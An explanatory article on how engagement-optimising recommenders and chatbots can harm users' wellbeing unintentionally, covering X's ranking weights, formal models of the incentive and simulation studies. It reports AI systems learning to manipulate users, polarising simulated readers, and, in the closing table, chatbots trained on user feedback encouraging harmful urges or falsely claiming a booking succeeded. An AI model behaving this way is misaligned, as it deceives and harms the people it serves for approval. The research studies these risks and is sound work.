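# How systems that optimise engagement can harm users' wellbeing without anyone intending it

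## What engagement metrics are and how harm could arise without intent

Engagement optimisation means adjusting an online service to increase its engagement metrics, which are measures of user activity such as clicks, likes, minutes watched, messages sent and return visits. Social media companies apply it to recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Chatbot companies can apply it to the way a chatbot talks. Critics fear that it leaves some people sadder, lonelier or less in control of their time. A company could cause such harm knowingly, but it could also happen without anyone intending it, because a process that keeps whatever raises a metric may settle on a strategy that raises it by making users worse off.

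The idea spread before there was much evidence for it. In an early essay for the effective altruism community, Vendrov and Nixon argued that the big recommender systems optimise metrics only weakly tied to what users care about. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

### From behaviour to a ranking score

A large platform may hold billions of items and has to pick a few dozen for each visit. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes the usual sequence. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the rest to a manageable pool, using methods that take little computing power. Ranking scores each candidate for this user at this moment, and re-ranking then adjusts the order for other goals,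 such as variety.

Engagement metrics do their most visible work at the ranking stage. Trained models estimate how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions on an item: like it, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end. A formula, the value model, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = weight(like) × P(like) + weight(reply) × P(reply) + …

The models learn the probabilities from past behaviour. In the traditional design, people at the company set the weights.

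X, formerly Twitter, has published the weights it gives to different user actions when ranking posts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the 2023 release was the first of its kind from a major platform. A much larger release followed in August 2026, although X kept back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the August weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that the particular viewer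 will take that action. That chance is on average over a thousand times lower for a report than for a like, so one report does not necessarily cancel 468 likes. The weights also change between releases. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unverified reading of later releases by a user named Mick, puts "not interested" at −47.52 by late September.

Suppose two posts compete for the top of Dana's feed, scored using only three of X's August weights and invented probabilities. One is a friend's holiday photo, which Dana has a 20% chance of liking, a 2% chance of replying to and a 0.2% chance of marking "not interested". The other insults her home town, and she has a 5% chance of liking it, a 6% chance of replying to it and a 0.4% chance of marking it "not interested".

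Photo: (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 5) − (0.002 × 43.2) = 0.114

Insult: (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.06 × 5) − (0.004 × 43.2) = 0.152

The system ranks the insult first. Dana is a quarter as likely to like it as the alternative and twice as likely to dismiss it, but the chance that she will reply adds more to its score than those two differences take away. The score doesn't include how she feels afterwards.

Actual formulas are much longer. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the X code, counts about sixty predictions per post. One is the number of seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post, weighted at 0.004 per second. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for apparently leaving out such implicit behaviour, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. If the blogger has read the code correctly, X has since added it to the formula.

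Although a chatbot has no list to rank, its operator can count messages per conversation, days on which a user returns, thumbs-up ratings and renewed subscriptions, and can use any of these measures to train the model or choose between versions. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that without constraints, such training rewards the model for winning approval by any means. A rater may approve of a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Flattery may also win approval, as OpenAI found with a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025.

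### Why companies count behaviour

Companies sometimes ask people how they feel instead. Moehring and colleagues list survey questions such as "Is this item worth your time?", and a platform can predict the answers and include them in the formula alongside clicks. But every visit produces behavioural data automatically, while a survey interrupts people and many ignore it. Behaviour is also more closely tied to revenue. On a platform funded by advertising, more time spent means more advertisements shown and more data for targeting them. TikTok's two key metrics, by the same account, are retention and time spent, and companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

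There is also a principled case for using engagement metrics. Economists routinely infer preferences from choices, and on that view an hour of watching is better evidence of what someone wants than a tick on a form. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) trace the problem to this assumption, whatever a platform's incentives. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, even though the guest had been hoping to eat less.

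In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that content close to the limit of what Facebook's rules allow draws more engagement on average, even from people who say afterwards that they dislike it. He called the pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues dispute that, because the ranking itself gives creators a reason to make such content. On either account, high engagement did not mean that users liked what they saw. The size of this gap depends on which signal is measured. Writing a long comment or changing a setting usually takes some thought, whereas pausing while scrolling takes none.

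### How three optimisers could reach a harmful strategy

An optimiser is a process that changes a system to raise a metric. The simplest one in a feed is a model that predicts the next click. Its horizon is a single step, so what the user does next week does not count towards its objective. It can still harm users by feeding a weakness they already have. *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025) presents a hypothesis from Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral student at Cornell who once had an eating disorder. She kept getting Instagram posts about food and exercise when she wanted entertainment. Each post was innocuous, so a moderator would have had no grounds to remove it. But a click predictor cannot distinguish obsession from enjoyment, and Firullo argues that obsession produces the stronger signal, so the user gets more of the same posts and responds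 more. No measurements yet support this proposed mechanism. Carroll and colleagues suspect that similar one-step learning explains part of the spread of angry posts and clickbait, which companies have had to demote deliberately.

A reinforcement learner tries actions and shifts towards those followed by more total reward over time, so a return visit on Thursday can count in favour of a video shown on Monday. Carroll and colleagues draw this as a diagram in which the recommender's action affects the user's state, the state affects later rewards, and the learner maximises total reward. In their technical sense, the learner has an incentive to change the user because one path from action to reward runs through the user's state.

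An app's learning algorithm might happen to show melancholy videos to some people at midnight. If those people sleep badly, cancel their plans and open the app more often the next day, the extra visits raise the estimated value of melancholy videos at midnight, and the algorithm shows more of them. This requires only a correlation between the action and later visits, not any concept of sadness in the software. Several platforms seem to have considered such long-horizon methods partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note the irony that these methods also allow slower strategies that are harder to spot.

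The company is also an optimiser, even if each model inside it optimises only one step ahead. Its engineers run A/B tests, giving users different versions of the product at random and keeping the version with the better engagement metrics. Suppose one test removes the notice telling people they have seen all the new posts, another moves notifications to the evening, and a third gives a chatbot a warmer goodbye that invites one more question. Each change raises engagement by a fraction of a percent, and each has an innocent reason. After two hundred such changes, the product may depend on keeping people from stopping, though nobody planned it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining and tuning, which could favour profitable long-term strategies even when each model optimises a short-term metric.

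A two-week test will also count a change as a success if it increases visits during those weeks but drives people away in the eighth month. Longer comparisons would catch this, and Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more. A company also differs from software because its employees can notice harm. If they see evidence of it and the company carries on, "nobody intended it" becomes a poor description. Cases about conduct of this kind reached court verdicts in 2026.

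### What manipulation means when nobody intends it

Whether this counts as "manipulation" depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues sort published definitions by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if influencing people raises the reward that a system receives in training. A system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. They use the term without claiming that the system has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is changing them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, both of which people notice, though they accept only persuasion.

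Harm is the hardest term to define. One proposed definition is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires guessing how she would have fared with no recommender, or with a different one.

No single criterion settles whether a system manipulates its users. A system may have an incentive to influence them but never act on it, and influence may be welcome, as when a student uses software that orders maths exercises so that she learns faster. Covertness is the most popular test, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy but warn that relying on it can backfire. For example, most people who use feeds know that the company wants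 their time, but few could say which of their weaknesses the ranking exploits.

The usual objection to calling these systems manipulative is that manipulation must be intentional. Susser and colleagues, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, include intention in their definition. On this view, a feed that makes people miserable is dangerous in the way a badly built road is, and calling it manipulative mistakes a defect for wrongdoing. Dropping the intent requirement also creates a practical problem, because a system that hit on a harmful trick once while trying actions at random would count as a manipulator.

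People who respond to this view accept that accidents are different, but they don't treat systematic patterns as accidents. Carroll and colleagues discuss a test under which a system counts as an agent if it would behave differently were its actions to affect the world differently. A reinforcement learner passes this test because, if melancholy videos began to reduce visits, further training would remove them. The company running A/B tests also passes, since it would have kept the end-of-feed notice if the notice had performed better. Not all philosophers require human manipulators to be fully aware of what they are doing. Baron requires only that they have an aim and are reckless about the means. Chatbots can combine an aim they were given with means that nobody planned. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Sabour and colleagues, who found that agents with hidden objectives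 could steer people towards harmful decisions without being told which tactics to use.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could infer intent from the designers or the product, or require foreseeable harm instead of intent, as in negligence.

The reply succeeds, at least for systems that reliably repeat whatever is rewarded. The choice of definition matters more for blame than for wellbeing, since a person can end up lonelier whichever definition is used. "Emergent manipulation" is a fair name for influence that works against a user's interests and arises from optimisation without a designer asking for it.

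### Measuring wellbeing and compulsive use

Public argument about social media and chatbots runs together several conditions that researchers measure separately.

| Term | Meaning | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | How well life is going, in the person's own judgement and feelings | Satisfaction with Life Scale: agreement with five statements, from 1 to 7 |
| Mood | Feelings over minutes or days | Short ratings of happiness or sadness, often several times a day by phone |
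| Depression | A disorder of lasting low mood or loss of interest, with symptoms such as poor sleep | Clinical interview; or the PHQ-9 questionnaire on nine symptoms over two weeks, scored 0 to 27, with 10 a usual threshold for follow-up |
| Isolation | A lack of social contact | Number of contacts, frequency of meetings, time alone |
| Loneliness | The feeling of having less contact than one wants | UCLA Loneliness Scale, with 20 items or a short form of three |
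| Heavy use | Many hours or many visits | Phone or platform logs; people's own estimates are less accurate |
| Compulsive use | Use that a person struggles to control and continues despite harm | Problematic use scales such as the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale: six questions about the past year, one of them on failed attempts to cut down |

Heavy use of a platform is not necessarily compulsive, and compulsive use is not necessarily heavy. A musician who promotes her concerts online may spend hours there without feeling any compulsion, while someone else may hate the forty minutes a day that he cannot give up. Company logs record the length of both kinds of use to the second but do not distinguish between them, so a metric based on minutes counts a minute of either equally.

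The Bergen scale includes a question about using social media to forget personal problems. Unhappy people will tend to score higher partly because of that question, so a correlation between low mood and the total score is weaker evidence about causes than it looks.

### Four conditions

Engagement optimisation can hurt people as a by-product. Videos that keep a teenager up late raise watch time and cost sleep, whether or not the tiredness leads to more watching. The stronger worry is that the bad state becomes the means, because isolated or unhappy people use the product more. For that, four conditions must hold together:

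1. The system can change the user's state.
2. The worse state raises measured use.
3. The optimiser can detect the gain.
4. Nothing, such as users quitting, outweighs the gain.

On the first condition, Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to recommender algorithms affected moods, beliefs and preferences. However, lowering someone's mood for an afternoon is a much smaller effect than making them lonely for a year, and if a system has little influence over people, trying to change them would do little to increase engagement. The second condition is a psychological claim that may be false, or true only of some people. Low mood could lead one person to use their phone and another to go to bed.

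Carroll and colleagues note that detection can fail because of limited data, insufficient training, low model capacity or convergence on a solution that is only locally best. If loneliness builds over months and each post adds only a little, the effect on visits may be too small to distinguish from noise. A click predictor counts only the next response, so it would not account for even a large effect on later visits.

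Optimists focus on the last condition. Firullo believes that happy users come back, so platforms' interests are closer to their users' than critics suppose, and misery that made people delete the app would lose an optimiser more engagement than it gained. Bad press and regulation also discourage platforms from harming users. But a user's departure counts against a strategy only if it lowers the metric within the period the system optimises over, and compulsive users by definition find it hard to leave.

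## Mathematical models of the incentive

A platform can serve people badly, even without changing them, if its metric is a poor measure of what they want. It can also gain by changing them. Researchers have modelled both problems, and much of the disagreement between the models is about whether an unhappy user stays or leaves.

### Longer sessions with less benefit

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a single visit, the platform wants its users to be happy but observes only how long each session lasts. The user looks at one item after another, and two systems in the user's mind influence when to stop. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead, but it controls the decision only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences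 as what the person actually wants.

Four numbers describe the content and the user's alternatives:

- v, the value, is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it still wants content.
- W, the outside option, is the benefit the user would get from spending the same time on something else.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to system 1 and so leads straight to the next one.

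While system 2 still wants content, each item brings a net benefit of v − W, and this part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those items costs the user W and brings nothing in return. Adding the two parts gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

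utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 knows these averages in advance. If the utility would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Moreishness therefore lengthens the session and lowers the utility. Suppose that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items per visit:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
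| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length will settle on ten items, where the user gains nothing from visiting. Just past that point, the user quits "cold turkey", and the platform cannot explain the drop because its metric had been rising steadily. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, maximising session length always leaves the user with no gain from visiting.

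Session length alone would not have revealed the problem. If p stays at 0 and the span rises to 0.9 instead, the user also looks at ten items, but the utility is 10.

More moreish content is sometimes also more valuable. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, from 2 when p = 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. Utility then peaks at about 6.5, with p near 0.55 and sessions of about six items. The longest sessions, of between 14 and 15 items, come when p is about 0.9, where utility has fallen back to zero. A company that gradually raised p to about 0.9 would help its users at first and then harm them, while engagement rose throughout.

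Engagement and usefulness can diverge even when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content isn't also the most useful, it must either be more moreish than the most useful content, or have a longer span and a lower value. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap might watch two good videos (v = 3, q = 0.5) and gain a utility of 4. A padded series (v = 1.2, q = 0.8) with no moreishness would keep the same person watching for five videos but provide a utility of 1.

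Maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A platform could check whether this case applies by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

The model omits users' mistakes about how much they will get from a visit and the ways content changes users, both of which matter for compulsive use. Because its users predict correctly, none of them keeps returning to an app that makes them worse off on average. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that economic models of addiction, unlike theirs, include the effect of past consumption on later utility.

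### How changing the user can pay

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change their users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives that results from its own behaviour. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It could make them easier to predict by changing what they want, or by changing who uses it, as when inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers and keep those with extreme views. Such shifts can also be welcome. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own data by preventing crashes.

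Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such shifts revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would act on it, and hidden otherwise. A click predictor that never receives data about later visits may have a hidden incentive to change users. An engineer who changes the training method risks revealing that incentive, even if the metric stays the same.

The change tested was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A company that keeps whichever version wins an A/B test does something similar.

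In one experiment, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect. Defecting therefore counts as passing the test, because it means later rewards aren't shaping the learner's behaviour. Ordinary learners passed, but large populations under population-based training often failed by cooperating, even though each learner in them still counted only the current round. A second test, in which a bad forecast now makes the next number easier to forecast, had the same outcome.

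Some populations failed even when selection took place after every round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round, and is therefore collecting the reward for it. The same correlation can lead Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to cooperate without any selection. Even when set to ignore future rewards, it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five, so an engineer can't rule out long-term strategies just by setting the horizon to one step.

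Krueger and colleagues' other experiment used a toy news recommender. Showing simulated readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests drift faster and further, though only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. The researchers showed that selection can speed up this drift, but the experiment is weak evidence about real readers because they wrote the drift into the simulation. Later simulations, including some of "user tampering", use more detailed models of users.

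### Having no incentive to change people

One remedy would be to remove the system's incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues point out that this is different from giving it an incentive to keep users as they are. People change their minds for good reasons, such as evidence and argument, and a system rewarded for keeping opinions fixed would have an incentive to withhold both.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt express this distinction mathematically in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. Their method scores each action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour, so an action gets no credit for reward it obtains by changing the delicate part.

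Their illustration is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes him in. The new method scores the short way as if he were still standing there, so pushing him gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short way and collects the 10 points, with no reason to pull him out.

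Farquhar and colleagues then reran the toy news recommender, treating readers' preferences as delicate. Preferences drifted more slowly and accuracy barely fell, but the drift didn't stop, because even random recommendations shift people's interests in that simulation. Removing the incentive is enough only if the side effects of the system's ordinary behaviour are harmless, which is difficult to prove. The method also needs an estimate of how users would have developed otherwise, and experiments alone can't provide one over several steps.

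Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different fix, context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from changes it caused. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the recommender. According to Farquhar and colleagues, swapping slows learning at first but eventually makes the recommender more accurate. A more accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so their interests drift further.

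### A worked example with two moods

This example and its numbers are invented. A user spends 30 minutes a day on an app when in an ordinary mood and g minutes more when in a low mood. Overnight, the chance of falling into a low mood is normally 0.1, and the chance of recovering from one is 0.5. The app can show mood-lowering content, which reduces use that day by 5 minutes, raises the chance of falling into a low mood to 0.4 and cuts the chance of recovery to 0.2.

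In the long run, the user must enter low moods as often as they leave them. If L is the share of days spent in a low mood, then (1 − L) × chance of falling = L × chance of recovery, which gives:

L = chance of falling / (chance of falling + chance of recovery)

Without the mood-lowering content, L = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, and average use is 30 + g/6 minutes a day. With it, L = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and average use is 25 + 2g/3. The harmful policy wins if

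25 + 2g/3 > 30 + g/6

which simplifies to g > 10. At g = 20 it produces 38.3 minutes a day against 33.3. The app gains five minutes, and the user is in a low mood on two days out of three instead of one in six. At g = 6 the harmful policy loses, with 29 minutes against 31.

A myopic optimiser never selects the harmful policy, however large g is, because showing the content always loses 5 minutes on the same day. The gain comes later, because showing the content today raises the chance of a low mood tomorrow by 0.3, and that excess shrinks to 40% of its size with each further day. An optimiser that counts today and tomorrow gains 0.3g and loses 5, so it selects the content if g exceeds 16.7 minutes. Counting one more day adds 0.12g and lowers the break-even point to 11.9. With no limit on the horizon, the total gain is g/2 and the break-even point is 10.

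A/B testing can measure effects over a longer period than the algorithm considers. Suppose g = 20 and both groups start with the normal mix of moods. The group that gets the mood-lowering content is 5 minutes behind on the first day, 1 minute ahead on the second and 3.4 minutes ahead on the third. After a week, the company would judge the content a success.

Farquhar and colleagues' method would remove the incentive here at any value of g. It would calculate use as if moods had followed their normal course, so the content would count only as a loss of 5 minutes. But the app would also get no credit for content that lifted someone out of a low mood. Rewarding the app for keeping moods as they are would be worse still, since showing such content would then lower its reward.

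The algebra shows that an optimiser could have an incentive to lower people's mood. Whether it does depends on g, which can only be estimated from data on people's moods and phone use. If g is negative, the optimiser gets more engagement by improving people's mood, and even a positive g may be too small to make up for the engagement lost at first.

### When unhappy users leave

So far the user in the example never quits. Suppose instead that g = 20 and that each day in a low mood carries a 1% chance that the user leaves for good. For a user who starts in an ordinary mood, the expected total use in minutes is:

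| Period counted | Without mood-lowering content | With mood-lowering content |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 973 | 1,034 |
| First 90 days | 2,790 | 2,606 |
| Until the user quits | 20,150 | 5,800 |

The harmful policy still produces more engagement over a month, but it produces less over three months and far less over the user's whole time on the app. Under either policy the user has an average of 100 low-mood days before quitting, but with the mood-lowering content this takes about 150 days instead of 600.

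The harm therefore occurs at intermediate horizons. An optimiser that counts only today's use does not harm the user, and neither does one that counts the user's whole time on the app. Between these, the horizon is long enough for the optimiser to gain from the user's low mood but too short for the losses from departures to outweigh that gain. The result for long horizons also depends on how scarce users are. If a new user immediately replaced each one who left, at no cost, the harmful policy would again produce more use at any long horizon, about 38 minutes a day against 33.

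Several models account for the possibility that users will leave. They usually start from the "bandit", a model of a system that learns by trial which option brings the most reward. In its standard form, the user stays whatever happens. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) lets dissatisfied users leave permanently, so a bad recommendation can lose the system every later reward from that person. The system must also work out each user's type, and may lose the user while doing so. For two types of user, the paper gives an algorithm whose average shortfall in reward per user, compared with the best possible policy, shrinks as more users arrive.

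People in such models usually leave because of poor recommendations. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) includes a simulation in which satisfaction rises with every click and falls with every item the user ignores. Under that rule, a lonely person who clicks on everything counts as satisfied and never leaves.

A platform may also have reason to hold back because people get tired of it. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, borrow the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with use as the predator and the user's interest as the prey. Use grows while interest is high, but heavy use depletes interest, and use then drops until interest recovers. Write λ for the rate of use, z for interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and b for the share of requests that the app answers by suggesting a break:

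dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − b)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − b)

Here α is the rate at which the habit fades and β is the strength with which good recommendations build it up. Interest recovers at a rate set by γ, and use depletes it at a rate set by δ. Setting both equations to zero gives the level at which use settles:

λ = (γ/δ) × (1 − α/(β(1 − b))) / (1 − b)

Some breaks raise this level if β is more than twice α, which means that recommendations build the habit much faster than it fades. For example, if α/β = 0.2 and γ/δ = 100 requests a week, use settles at 80 requests without breaks and at about 94 if the app answers one request in five with a break. An app that maximises λ, as Saig and Rosenfeld's does, would therefore suggest breaks even if wellbeing were not part of its objective. But only four fifths of those 94 requests lead to content, so the number of items shown falls from 80 to 75,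 and a company that earns money from each item would earn less by offering breaks.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform has even less reason to offer breaks. A break in this model is an item with little moreishness and little value that doesn't satisfy the wish for content. If breaks with no moreishness or value replace a tenth of the items in the first table's p = 0.8 case, the user's utility rises from 1 to about 1.9. The session shortens from 9 items to about 8.1, so a platform that judges the change by session length would reverse it.

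In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) model an app whose users can return after leaving and whose revenue can conflict with user satisfaction. Each item earns the app some revenue and adds to or subtracts from the user's accumulated satisfaction, which determines the chance that the user stays for another step. A factor they call friction makes users who have left less likely to return. They solve the case where revenue trades off against satisfaction at a constant rate and the chance of staying changes only at certain satisfaction thresholds. The app's best policy is then either to bring satisfaction to one of these thresholds and hold it there, or to show the highest-earning content forever while satisfaction falls without limit.

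One of their results is that users who are harder to win back can get better treatment. In their example, moderately satisfied users stay with a probability of 60% at each step and enthusiastic ones with a probability of 99%, and the app discounts each later step by a further 10%. Suppose that the app earns 1 unit at every step when the user is present. If users who have left are as likely to return at each step as present users are to stay, a moderately satisfied user is worth 6.4 units and an enthusiastic one 9.9. If users who leave never return, the figures are 2.2 and 9.2. Making a user enthusiastic is therefore worth 3.5 units in the first case and 7.0 in the second. If it meant giving up 3.8 units of revenue, the app would gain from it only in the second case. Push notifications make it easier to bring people back, so in this model they can weaken an app's reason to keep its users satisfied.

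Calvano and colleagues also prove that if a user is valuable enough, and their use depends strongly enough on their satisfaction, an app loses money by leaving them dissatisfied more than a small fraction of the time. This result is the best formal support for the optimists' claim that platforms need happy users. It offers the least protection to compulsive users, because their use hardly depends on their satisfaction.

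The result also depends on an assumption in Calvano and colleagues' model that critics of engagement optimisation would dispute, namely that greater satisfaction never makes a user less likely to stay. This would rule out a positive g if satisfaction meant good mood, but the two can differ, because a lonely person may be quite satisfied with an app that fills their evenings. The app can then keep that person satisfied, as the theorem requires, while its operator still has no incentive to make them less lonely.

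## Simulations and training experiments

A strategy can increase engagement in theory and still be too hard for a learning algorithm to find. Researchers have studied this by training algorithms on simulated users, whose hidden opinions the researchers can read at every step. Simulated users follow the rules or instructions the researchers give them, so the results depend heavily on those choices.

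### A recommender that polarised its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied a strategy they call user tampering, in which a recommender changes a user's opinions so that later recommendations earn more engagement. Their test compares the policy the system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users like. If the two ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting its influence over the user.

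Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a feed that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Of the five simulated users, the "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. The "strong right" user has the reverse preferences, and the other three are two moderates and a centrist. Preferences change only when a left- or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, which raises that user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarised, and they say they simplified it greatly.

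The algorithm is Q-learning. It receives only how many articles from each source it has recommended and how many of them the user has clicked, not the users' click probabilities.

After training, the system handled partisan users in three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing user centrist and left-wing articles, and her clicks revealed her politics. In the second quarter, it showed her mainly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often than she would have at the start. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom the polarising rule didn't affect, mostly got centrist articles. The same phases appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tried the system on four new users with different preferences.

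An invented example shows how recommending unpopular articles can increase total clicks. Suppose that each right-wing article multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles alone would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If she sees seven right-wing articles first, those get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the 75% maximum, and the 23 left-wing articles that follow get about 17.

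In the experiment, tampering earned little more reward than a much cruder baseline policy, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on tampering even though a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. However, about a third of the baseline's random articles come from the opposing side, so it also polarises partisan users a little.

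The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can learn how its users change and use this differently on different people. Because the users are simulated, it doesn't establish that real readers respond this way. The simulated users also can't leave, so the system loses only a few clicks when it shows them a run of articles they dislike.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Real platforms don't know how their users' preferences change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed learning this from records of what users saw and chose. A model trained on these records infers each user's preferences and predicts how they will change. Before launching a new recommender, a company could run it on this model and check the predicted effect on users' preferences.

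Carroll and colleagues suggest two standards against which the company could judge the outcome: the preferences the user started with, and those the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the changes under the random recommender "natural" shifts. They estimate how much engagement the items a user chose would have earned under each set of preferences. If a feed turns a cookery fan into someone who watches only street fights, its videos score well by his new preferences but badly by his old ones. Adding the scores for both standards to the recommender's objective penalises it for moving people far from either one.

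They tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting near 130°. The users drift towards whatever preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers made the users' choices less random near two points on the circle, 80° and 270°. More predictable users are easier to engage, so a recommender can gain by steering people to those points. They trained one-step and long-horizon recommenders, with and without the penalty:

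| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, from items that would have been worth nothing to the same users at the start. The one-step recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less strongly.

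With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender stayed much closer to both standards, but its engagement fell by about 30%, leaving it less engaging than the plain one-step recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but a company that chooses between versions of its product on differences of a fraction of a percent would be unlikely to agree.

Those figures come from recommenders trained with access to the true rules of the simulation. When the researchers trained the penalised recommender on the learned model instead, it did nearly as well, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The learned model was less reliable for predicting how far a recommender would shift people's preferences. It estimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's score by natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher overall, so a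 company could have used it to choose between the two, but would have underestimated the shift caused by the unpenalised one.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting is like this. Their method also requires knowing how preferences translate into choices. "Natural" is a questionable label for the effects of a random feed, which in this simulation moved users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

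Both of these studies concern opinions and preferences, not mood. Neither simulation includes sadness, loneliness or loss of control.

### Chatbots trained for approval

A recommender chooses from a list, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies, so it can hit on tactics that no designer put among its options. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win good ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

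| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence, and wants support for acting on it | Encourage the urge |
| Booking-assistance | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
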